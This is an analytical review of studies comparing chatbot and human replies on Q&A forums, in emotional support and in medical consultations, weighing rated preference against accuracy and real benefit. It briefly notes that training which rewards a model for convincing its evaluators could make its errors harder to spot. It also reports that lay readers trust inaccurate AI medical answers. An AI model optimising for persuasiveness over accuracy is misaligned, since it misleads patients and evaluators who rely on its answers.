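In *Too Good to Be Real?*, a preprint from September 2026, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues paired AI answers with answers that ordinary users had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They showed 134 such pairs to 100 university students. For each pair, the students said both which answer looked more like a real platform user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

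The AI answer seemed less human in 93.3% of the pairs, but it won the preference vote in 60.4% (95% interval 52.0% to 68.3%). Zhang and colleagues also report that the two verdicts pointed to different answers in 56.7% of pairs. These three figures are enough to work out the full result:

| | AI answer preferred | Human answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer seemed more human | 7 pairs | 2 pairs |
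| Human answer seemed more human | 74 pairs | 51 pairs |

The AI answer still won 74 (59%) of the 125 pairs in which it seemed less human.

The 93.3% can't be compared directly with the 71% in Aharoni and colleagues' study, because it is based on a majority vote among 100 people for each pair. A majority can be right almost every time even if many individuals are wrong. By majority vote, Aharoni and colleagues' participants identified GPT-4 in all ten pairs. The students also weren't asked to find an AI, and a carefully edited answer by a human professional might also look unlike the work of a typical platform user.

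Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't rule out the possibility that putting both questions on the same page influenced the students' responses. Some students may have become reluctant to endorse an answer because they had just decided that it looked artificial. But the instruction to treat the two questions as separate judgements may have encouraged them to respond differently to each.

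The preprint also tests the effect of style, using rewrites that keep more of the substance than Garcia and colleagues' did. Zhang and colleagues had a model find passages in AI answers that over-explained, such as numbered steps and spelled-out links between evidence and claims, and replace them without changing the position or the facts. In the tests with one model, DeepSeek, this made the answers 29% shorter. Other AI models judged about nine in ten of a sample of rewritten answers to be as useful as the originals. Against human answers, the rewritten versions won 67.4% of pairs (59.0% to 74.8%). The intervals for the original and rewritten answers overlap too much to show that the rewriting helped, but there is no sign that it hurt. This makes it less likely that the original answers won because they were long and explicitly reasoned, unless the more vivid or emotional wording that the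 method allowed made up for what it removed.

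## Emotional support: chatbots against crisis-line volunteers and therapists

A person who writes about a bereavement or a quarrel may want sympathy more than advice. Expressing care is much of the purpose of an emotional support reply, whereas it counts as style in an answer to a medical question about a swallowed toothpick. If a chatbot expresses care better in writing than people do, it has a real advantage.

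The word "empathy" covers three things, so it still matters which one a study measures. Perceived empathy is a reader's impression of the text. Felt concern is whether the writer actually cares, which no rating of a text can establish, since a volunteer who cares deeply may write clumsily. Benefit is whether the recipient feels or copes better afterwards, which may not happen even when the reply is beautifully written.

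### Ten accounts and two groups of human writers

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) measured perceived empathy in four preregistered experiments with 556 raters. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. The people in the accounts were hypothetical, so there was no real recipient for a reply to help.

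GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them. In the first two experiments, ten lay writers from Prolific also answered every account. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked them by compassion, and the researchers kept the replies of the five ranked highest. The human writers in the last two experiments, whom Ovsyannikova and colleagues call experts, were five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which offer emotional support through several helplines.

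Raters read each account with one human reply and one by GPT-4. They scored both replies from 1 to 5 for compassion, then made a forced choice of the one that better addressed the experience. In the first experiment, 54 raters who didn't know the authors gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the lay writers 3.50. In the second and third, the researchers told about half of the raters who had written each reply:

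| Human writers | Authors | GPT-4's lead in compassion | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lay writers | Hidden | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected lay writers | Named | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Hidden | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Named | 0.38 | 62% |

Across both conditions of the third experiment, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 for compassion and the volunteers 3.47. Telling raters whether each response came from an AI or a human roughly halved GPT-4's lead in the forced choice, from 1.05 to 0.49 in log-odds, and reduced its lead in compassion by 0.45 points. The drop in compassion combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human one, and is somewhat larger than the 0.3-point effect of labels on empathy ratings of the Reddit replies. With the labels, raters still chose GPT-4's response most of the time.

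### What the volunteers were expert in

The crisis-line volunteers did no better than the lay writers. GPT-4 had larger leads over the volunteers, and when Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the two human groups directly, raters found the lay writers' replies no less compassionate and preferred neither group. So the experts were no harder for GPT-4 to beat than lay people who write kindly.

The volunteers are trained for telephone calls, where they can ask a question, hear how the person sounds and wait while they cry. A single written reply allows none of that. The researchers had also picked the lay writers for the compassion of their written replies, whereas they only checked the volunteers' replies for quality and then used them all. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that time pressure and compassion fatigue may hold professionals back, but that seems more likely to affect them at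 the end of a long shift than when writing ten replies for a study.

GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments. It led the lay writers in the second experiment by 0.67 points for bad experiences and 0.24 for good ones, and the volunteers in the third by 0.71 and 0.51. The volunteers trailed GPT-4 by about as much as the lay writers did on bad experiences, where crisis training ought to help most. They trailed by more than the lay writers did on good experiences, which crisis-line volunteers presumably hear little about. Different people rated the two experiments, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

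In this study, "expert" therefore means someone who has learned to support distressed callers by voice. The result shows that such people don't necessarily write more compassionate messages than others. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 could do their job, because testing that would require a conversation.

### Perceived responsiveness as an explanation

The fourth experiment was designed to explain why GPT-4 seemed more compassionate. Fifty-eight raters compared replies by GPT-4 and the volunteers to six of the accounts, and were told who wrote each reply. Besides compassion, they rated three components of perceived responsiveness: how far each reply showed understanding (for example by paraphrasing the experience), validated the person's feelings and expressed care. GPT-4 scored higher on understanding (3.23 against 2.99), validation (3.54 against 3.24) and care (3.24 against 2.69), with the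 largest gap on care.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues conclude that responsiveness explains part of GPT-4's 0.50-point lead in compassion. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference another accounts for. Responsiveness accounted for between 0.18 and 0.39 points (the 95% interval), or roughly one third to four fifths of the lead.

The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same raters scored the same texts for both responsiveness and compassion. A rater who liked a reply overall would score it higher on both, and the analysis would find mediation even if responsiveness had no effect on compassion ratings. The care items also include expressing empathy, which is very close to compassion. An experiment that added or removed one element, such as the paraphrase, and left the rest of the reply unchanged would be better evidence.

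The paper also reports that GPT-4's lead in responsiveness was larger for bad experiences (0.64) than for good ones (0.36). These figures are probably a copying error, because they are the same as those given for compassion, and they average 0.50, while the overall lead in responsiveness was 0.27.

### Couple therapists who knew about the contest

The physicians on Reddit didn't know that anyone would compare them with a chatbot, but in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told 13 experts that their replies would compete with ChatGPT's. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and nine had a background in couple therapy. Each had a month to answer nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy. In an example the researchers used, a partner who has been feeling low says that being told to "snap out of it" makes them feel misunderstood.

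The experts worked in two groups, and each group voted for the other's best reply to each scene. Only the winning replies went to the raters. The research team also picked the best of several replies by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. ChatGPT's long prompt explained the "common factors" of therapy (qualities that different schools of therapy share, such as empathy and a good working alliance), and the raters later scored the replies on much the same qualities. The experts also knew about these criteria, but ChatGPT probably followed them more literally.

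A panel of 830 American adults read one reply to each scene, chosen at random from the two. They rated it from 1 to 7 on five statements, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, and guessed who had written it. They recognised therapists' replies as human 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's as artificial 51.2% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between scenes, from 33% to 78% for the therapists' replies and from 34% to 75% for ChatGPT's. An accuracy of 33% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so readers did have ideas about how a chatbot writes, but those ideas were often wrong.

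ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 on the total score, which runs from 5 to 35, and the therapists' averaged 26.12. That is a lead of about a third of a point per statement. Hatch and colleagues report it as a standardised difference of 1.63, nearly twice the pooled figure for medical answers, but the two aren't comparable. A difference of 1.60 points can only equal 1.63 standard deviations if the standard deviation is about one point, and individual ratings varied far more than that, as these averages show:

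| | Participant guessed a therapist | Participant guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapists' replies | 28.80 | 22.74 |

The gaps between the two columns alone imply a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points among ratings of the same source. By the usual definition of effect size, ChatGPT's lead was therefore at most about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect.

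Hatch and colleagues suggest that the gap between the columns may reflect "technophobia". As in Garcia and colleagues' study, though, some participants may have disliked a reply first and then guessed that ChatGPT wrote it, so the table doesn't show that belief about the author matters more than the text.

ChatGPT's replies were 1.91 times as long as the therapists' and more positive in tone. They contained more nouns and adjectives even after the researchers adjusted for length. Hatch and colleagues think this may mean that ChatGPT put the couple's problem in context better, and that the panel rewarded it. That is possible, but the extra nouns and adjectives could also be padding.

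The researchers also used software to estimate how "empathic" rather than "apathetic" each reply was, along with several similar contrasts. They adjusted these estimates, but not the panel's ratings, for length and wording. The adjustment reduced ChatGPT's lead in empathy from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations and its lead in "connecting" language from 1.00 to 0.83. Neither adjusted lead was reliably different from zero. But with only 36 replies, the adjusted interval for empathy runs from −0.73 to 1.18, which is consistent with a large lead for either side. The study therefore doesn't show how much length affected the human raters.

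In a *Correction* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues added that the first author owns a therapy business and earns money from seeing clients. It isn't obvious which result that interest would favour.

### Recipients who felt heard

All these raters were judging support meant for somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had recipients judge the replies. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by an AI or a lay person. The researchers varied the source label separately from the true author, as Ruben and colleagues did with the Reddit replies.

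Recipients felt more heard and better understood after an AI's reply than after a person's, and they found the AI's reply more accurate. Labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' account of the study, the two effects about cancelled out when every label was true, and recipients felt equally heard by the AI and the person. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes the same "dueling effects" across the wider literature.

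Yin and colleagues then had third-party raters assess the content of the replies. The AI kept to emotional support more consistently, while people gave more practical suggestions. This difference shows a limit of using feeling heard as a measure. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may feel less heard by a person who suggests talking to the manager first, but still be better off for the suggestion.

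### The same reply under a human name

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote all the replies. Participants shared emotional experiences of their own and were told that the reply came from either another person or an AI. They found the replies more empathetic when told that a person had written them. The effect held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect for medical replies.

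The human label made the most difference when a reply emphasised shared feeling and care, and less when it mainly showed understanding, as one would expect if readers want concern that the writer actually feels. Rating "I feel for you" lower when it comes from a chatbot need not be prejudice, because the sentence is true only if its author has the feeling, whereas a summary of someone's problem can be accurate whoever wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also allow that some of the penalty may be legitimate scepticism.

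Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it lower for empathy and support. Nobody had told them to suspect this, so here too they may have suspected AI because they already had a low opinion of the reply. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were also willing to wait days or weeks for a response from a human.

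Some messages are meant only to show that the sender cares. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* describes interviews about caring messages for young people in a setting where suicide is a concern. Most participants reacted badly when asked how they would feel if an AI template generated the messages and the care team then approved them. One recalled that a teacher had used AI to write a school recommendation, and that "it hurt a little bit".

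Users of real chatbots are more divided. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a stress-management chatbot, one participant called the "mimicking empathy" annoying. Another knew a program had written the message but still found it kind.

### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants read or described a situation, chose a human or an AI to respond, and then rated that source's reply on a seven-point scale. Replies were always correctly labelled as human or AI. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in every row of the table below except the third, which uses accounts from Ovsyannikova and colleagues and the human and GPT-4 replies to them.

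| Human writers | Situations | Choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants (online participants) | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Research assistants (student participants) | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Selected lay writers and crisis-line volunteers | Imagined | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Online participants | The recipient's own | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings are for empathy, except in the first row, where they combine empathy with how connected, comforted and cared for the reader felt. The AI's lead is much smaller in the third row, where the human replies were more carefully chosen, so weaker human replies are a likely reason for the large leads in the first two rows.

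Choosing who will reply and rating a reply are different judgments, although Wenger and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, raters who saw both replies and were told who wrote each picked GPT-4's 62% of the time. In Wenger and colleagues' third study, which drew on the same material, participants picked the human 62.1% of the time before seeing any reply. The groups differed in other ways too, but participants in the study of Appiah's column showed a similar change after reading the advice.

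The study in the last row is the closest to ordinary life. 148 people described six situations from their own lives in which they would have liked an empathetic response, and 140 returned to read replies to one or two of them. They rated the AI's replies slightly higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. However, they had chosen which situations went to which source. If they sent the AI the problems that suited it, its ratings would be higher than in a randomised comparison.

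Participants in all four studies also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. A long, attentive message is evidence of effort when it comes from a friend but not when it comes from GPT-4o, so readers who judge effort from the text can easily be misled about how much anyone cared. The AI's replies had no consistent advantage over good human replies in how authentic they felt or how connected participants felt to the responder.

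### Whether recipients felt better afterwards

Wenger and colleagues conclude that people benefit from AI empathy. They measured agreement with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted". Such self-reports are closer to a measure of benefit than a third party's ratings, but participants are still judging the reply. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, also measured participants' mood, anxiety and stress. They ran six experiments with 3,341 participants, and two of the experiments compared real people with a real chatbot.

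In the first of these live experiments, from the summer of 2023, 448 people described a recent bad encounter, such as an argument with a coworker or rudeness from a stranger. Each sent the description to GPT-3.5 or to another participant and got one reply. People who wrote to the chatbot were less afraid of being judged than those who wrote to a person (1.39 against 1.74 on a five-point scale). But negative mood, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups (P values from .45 to .73).

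Raveendhran and Foulk nevertheless report that AI support improves well-being by reducing the fear of judgement. Their evidence from this experiment is an indirect effect, in which recipients of AI support feared judgement less and people who feared it less also felt better. The two researchers had predicted only this indirect effect, because they expected the quality of individual replies to vary so much. But an indirect effect doesn't show that the chatbot left anyone better off overall. The human replies may have helped in some other way that made up for the fear. People who were already upset may also have worried more about being judged, in which case reducing the worry might do little for their mood.

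The second live experiment, in November 2024, used GPT-4o and let 401 participants have a back-and-forth conversation. They then rated how much they could rely on such support to improve their mood and reduce their anxiety and stress. Ratings for the chatbot and the human again did not differ significantly (P = .25). Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of just under 0.3, so either could have missed a smaller one.

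Every group in these two experiments received a reply, so the ties don't show that either kind of support worked. Writing about the encounter may have helped by itself. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. The human supporters were also other participants, so the experiments compared AI with willing strangers rather than with therapists or crisis volunteers.

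In the other four experiments, everyone received support from the same source, and only the label differed. In two of them, which date from 2021, before ChatGPT, participants imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them and then heard a recorded message of support. In the one with the larger effect, participants who thought the message came from an AI reported less anxiety than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.19 against 3.73 on a five-point scale). This is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' results, since a person can find an AI less caring and also less likely to judge them.

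In the remaining two, participants chatted with GPT-4o about their own bad encounters, after being told it was either an AI or a hotline worker. Those told it was an AI were more likely to say that its empathy had exceeded their expectations. In the preregistered one, they averaged 71.92 on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", against 65.49 for those told it was human. But they had started out rating AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18, so the higher score doesn't mean that they found the AI more empathetic than a person.

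The other experiment is harder to reconcile with Rubin and colleagues' work, because participants rated the support as more effective under the AI label (3.00 against 2.59). Some of those who expected a hotline worker may have noticed that they were talking to a chatbot and felt let down, but the researchers didn't test this. They also hadn't preregistered this experiment.

Raveendhran and Foulk took all their measurements right after the support, and Wenger and colleagues took theirs when participants read the replies, with no later follow-up in either case. Raveendhran and Foulk think people who use chatbots for support more often may come to expect more empathy from them, which would remove the advantage chatbots get from low expectations. But Wenger and colleagues suggest that good experiences with AI could make people more willing to choose it.

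Later effects matter especially when the trouble involves someone else, as it did in Raveendhran and Foulk's live experiments. A reply that comforts a person after a quarrel could make it easier or harder to reconcile later, particularly if it takes their side.

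## Medical answers checked for accuracy and for use

Most of the studies so far asked people what they thought of an answer. In medicine, researchers can also compare an answer with a known diagnosis, or see what people decide after reading it. They can then distinguish rated quality (what raters think of an answer) from accuracy (whether its medical claims are right) and usefulness (whether it helps the person who receives it understand what is wrong and what to do). Ayers and colleagues measured the rated quality of answers to Reddit questions but did not separately check their accuracy.

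Raters may prefer a chatbot's answers because they are more accurate, or even though they aren't. A chatbot can also be accurate without helping the person using it. Some medical evidence supports each of these three possibilities.

### Whether lay readers notice inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay readers trust an answer less when it is less accurate. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too.

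Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate. "Yes" counted for 3 points, "maybe" for 2 and "no" for 1. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points went into a high-accuracy group (56%), and the rest into a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten answers without learning who had written them. The answers were drawn from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors. All three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length can't explain much of the result.

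| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Ratings were only slightly lower for low-accuracy answers than for high-accuracy ones, by about 0.2 standard deviations for trust and 0.14 for willingness to follow the advice. The differences in willingness were not statistically significant across the three kinds of answer. A larger study might well confirm a small drop in willingness, but readers who accept 87% of low-accuracy answers as valid cannot be relied on to catch errors.

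The "low-accuracy" group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. An answer that one physician called accurate and the other three called "maybe" totals 9 points, which was low enough to put it in that group. The grading physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and a follow-up suggests that this affected their grades. When three of them also graded the doctors' answers, they rated the AI's answers clearly less accurate. Six other physicians, who graded both sets without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy (P = .23). The panels had different members, which may explain part of the contrast. But if knowing the source made the first panel harsher, some of the "low-accuracy" answers were probably acceptable, and lay readers were less gullible than the paper's title implies.

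Lay readers trusted both kinds of AI answer more than the doctors' answers on average, and found them much easier to understand. Blinded physicians saw no difference in accuracy. So these readers preferred the AI's answers without any sign that they were more accurate. This conclusion doesn't depend on the high and low groups.

One printed example shows how this can happen. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the treatment, a tube between the ribs to let the air out. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might improve the condition but that "this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's sentence is easier to read than the doctor's explanation and sounds prudent. A reader would need to know some medicine to see that it misses the cause of the problem.

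Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for later models, which also make things up. That is plausible for readers' ability to spot errors, since readers' medical knowledge hasn't improved. It is less plausible for the harm done, which also depends on the number of errors, and later models may make fewer than GPT-3, which is very old. Training that rewards a model for convincing its evaluators could also make the remaining errors harder to spot.

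### AMIE against physicians in text consultations

Answering a single question is only a small part of what a doctor does. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whole consultations in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, measuring both preference and accuracy. Their system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), is a Google language model trained to interview and diagnose patients.

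The study copied a medical school exam format in which a candidate interviews an actor who plays a patient. In each of 159 scenarios with a known diagnosis, an actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialist physicians who later read the chats knew which ones were with AMIE. After each chat, AMIE or the physician wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan.

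The specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 questions, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. Its diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on the list (P = .002) or the first several. The physicians listed about five diagnoses on average and AMIE listed more, which helps AMIE when the whole list counts but not when only the first diagnosis does.

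The specialists saw no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians on two questions, both about safety. These were whether the consultant had made anything up and whether it had recommended more urgent care when appropriate. A reader who sees only the headline count might assume that AMIE did better on these too.

To test whether AMIE diagnosed better because it interviewed better, Tu and colleagues gave it the transcripts of the physicians' chats and asked it for diagnoses. An automated evaluator found these about as accurate as the diagnoses AMIE had made from its own chats, and more accurate than the physicians'. The physicians had therefore collected the information they needed, but AMIE was better at interpreting it. The actors rated AMIE's conversations higher on nearly every question, although these conversations had brought out no more diagnostic information, so the higher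 ratings and the more accurate diagnoses seem to have come from separate abilities.

AMIE's training targeted both diagnosis and empathy. The preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMIE was trained on thousands of simulated consultations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic. The critic had the correct diagnosis and checked whether the doctor had asked enough to reach it, had been empathetic and professional, and had avoided asking too many questions at once. A system trained this way should do well on an exam that scores empathy and diagnosis, but its success doesn't mean that a chatbot trained only on readers' approval would also be accurate.

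### What physicians lose by typing

Tu and colleagues used text chat for the consultations because most people use language models that way. They call this their most important limitation, since the physicians weren't used to consulting by text. The physicians also had to spend time typing and couldn't use their voices, and AMIE wrote more words per consultation than they did.

In a later Google study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten primary care physicians and a new version of AMIE each handled the same 100 scenarios by video call. The physicians could see, hear and speak to the actors but had to keep their own cameras off because AMIE had no face to show.

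AMIE's first diagnosis was still right more often than the physicians' (91% of cases compared with 77%, P = .039). However, its advantage with the actors was much smaller than in the text study. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. The difference in empathy was not significant, and neither was their preference for the physicians in building rapport and partnership.

The two studies differed in several ways besides the medium, including the scenarios, the physicians and the model underneath AMIE. A newer model should have widened AMIE's lead, though, so the medium is a plausible reason the lead shrank. AMIE also consulted by text in the video study, and the actors rated its conduct largely the same as over video, so typing seems to have little effect on how the actors rate AMIE. No physicians typed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much typing affects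 physicians' ratings.

Nagda and colleagues think earlier text studies may have underestimated physicians, who are more used to consulting by telephone or video than by text. The concern applies beyond AMIE, because the Reddit study and most later medical comparisons also compared a chatbot with doctors in writing.

The video study also shows that an interface can make people feel better understood without making diagnoses more accurate. Actors who used AMIE by video gave it 90% for making them feel that their concerns were fully understood, compared with 81% from those who used it by text. Its diagnoses were about equally accurate either way.

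The physicians who reviewed the recordings also disagreed with the actors about empathy. The physicians gave AMIE 82% and the human physicians 71%, a significant lead that the actors did not report. The actors were not real patients, but they were closer to a patient's position than the reviewers were. This fits the suspicion that third-party raters overestimate how much chatbots' expressions of care mean to the person receiving them, although one study with 15 actors can't establish it.

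### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston, rather than on actors who know what is wrong with them and have rehearsed how to describe it. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched over a video call, ready to step in. The physicians never had to stop a chat. They added something three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

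Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). The diagnosis was in AMIE's top three for 75% and first for 56%. That last figure is well below the 91% from the simulated video consultations. The two figures come from different versions of AMIE, and a chat before the appointment provides no examination or test results. Real complaints are probably also messier than scripted ones.

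Even the 90% needs some caution. Before the clinic's physicians saw each patient, they received a transcript of the chat that included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested largely on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, the list and the final diagnosis matched partly for that reason. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher for these 52 patients, which could reflect this influence or, more simply, that conditions that need no test are easier to recognise. The researchers scored only AMIE against the final diagnosis, so there is no matching figure for the physicians.

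The AMIE study compared the quality of the AI and human answers, and it went further than most studies in removing differences of style. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists for each patient to the same length. They also had a language model rewrite both treatment plans into one template and checked a sample of the rewrites for changes in meaning. Physicians who then guessed the source were right 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

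The raters saw no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they found the physicians' plans more practical (P = .003) and more cost-effective (P = .004). In the earlier text study with actors, specialists had preferred AMIE's diagnoses and plans. Removing the style may explain some of the change. But the Boston physicians also had advantages that the earlier ones lacked, since they met the patient, could order an examination, knew how their clinic worked and had often read what AMIE wrote.

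The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show that the chats improved anyone's care. The closest evidence is from the physicians' surveys. In the 44 cases where physicians had been able to read the transcript and returned a survey, they called the preparation helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. Patients also reported high satisfaction, but nobody asked them to rate a human interviewer for comparison.

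### Physicians' criteria in place of a preference

Diagnoses are easy to check because they can be right or wrong. Much medical advice is harder to score, and an overall vote doesn't show why raters chose an answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, instead scores answers against criteria that physicians write in advance for each conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, grouped into seven themes, and scores answers along five dimensions.

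In the Reddit exchange about the swallowed toothpick, for example, the clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply, although only the physician said when to go to an emergency room. If they had scored the replies against a list of criteria that included this warning, the chatbot would have lost points for omitting it, however kindly it wrote, and anyone reading the scores could have seen why.

Written criteria also let evaluators examine a model's worst answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that scores fell by a third when the test counted worst-case performance. It also reports that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Averaging raters' preferences would hardly reveal these weaknesses. Raters will usually prefer a chatbot that gives a pleasant,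 sensible answer 19 times and misses an emergency once, even though the one failure may matter more than the other 19 answers combined.

Under these criteria, an answer earns points for covering what the physicians thought of, so a longer answer has more chances to score. The criteria are also expert opinions about what a good answer contains, so a high score doesn't measure whether a patient recovered sooner or even understood the advice.

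The AMIE video study used similar lists, with 20 points for each scenario. AMIE earned 85% of the points for communication and the physicians 68%, but the actors who had been in the conversations leaned towards the physicians for rapport. Raters using a list can check whether a consultant asked about the patient's worries more easily than whether the patient felt at ease.

The developer's interest also matters. OpenAI built HealthBench and sells models that do well on it, and Google's researchers designed the AMIE simulations in which AMIE won. Having outside physicians write the criteria or rate the answers limits how far a company can tilt the scores, but the company still chooses the tasks and can train its next model with its own test in mind. Results from groups with nothing to sell therefore carry extra weight, especially results on what happens when ordinary people use these systems.

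### Accurate chatbots and the people who use them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

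Participants read a scenario, imagined being in it, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

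The control group, who mostly searched the web, named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did, even though the chatbots could name one 19 times out of 20. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts its success rate somewhat below one half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

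Part of the loss happened before the chatbot gave its answer, as the conversations show:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message left out important information in 16. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. A physician would normally ask for the missing details, but HealthBench showed that models are weak at seeking context. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

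The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants chose from the models' suggestions. Relevant conditions came up in at least about two thirds of the conversations, but participants named one only about a third of the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random. Similarly, Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers shown single answers barely distinguished between those of high and low accuracy.

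It also shows that the 94.9% slightly overstates how well the models did. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, whatever else it contained. A doctor can use a list with one right item and two wrong ones because they know how to rule conditions out, but a person at home has to guess. The same reservation applies to AMIE's 90% in Boston, which was scored on lists of up to seven diagnoses, although those patients had an appointment with a physician who could go through the list with them.

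Accuracy didn't predict which chatbot helped most. Command R+ named relevant conditions most often in conversation, but its users listed the fewest on average. The differences between the models are small enough to be chance. If the pattern holds up, the way a model presents its suggestions may matter as much as whether the right one is among them. Style would then have practical value beyond making answers enjoyable to read, since a clear order of likelihood or a plain instruction could help someone act on sound advice. Confident phrasing could do the opposite. One participant explained a decision with "the AI seemed pretty confident".

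These people were responding to a written scenario rather than a real illness and had nothing at stake, so they may have left out some details because they took less care than someone with a real headache would. But the scenario gave them the relevant symptoms, while a sick person has to work out which symptoms are relevant. It isn't obvious whether people who were actually ill would have done better or worse.

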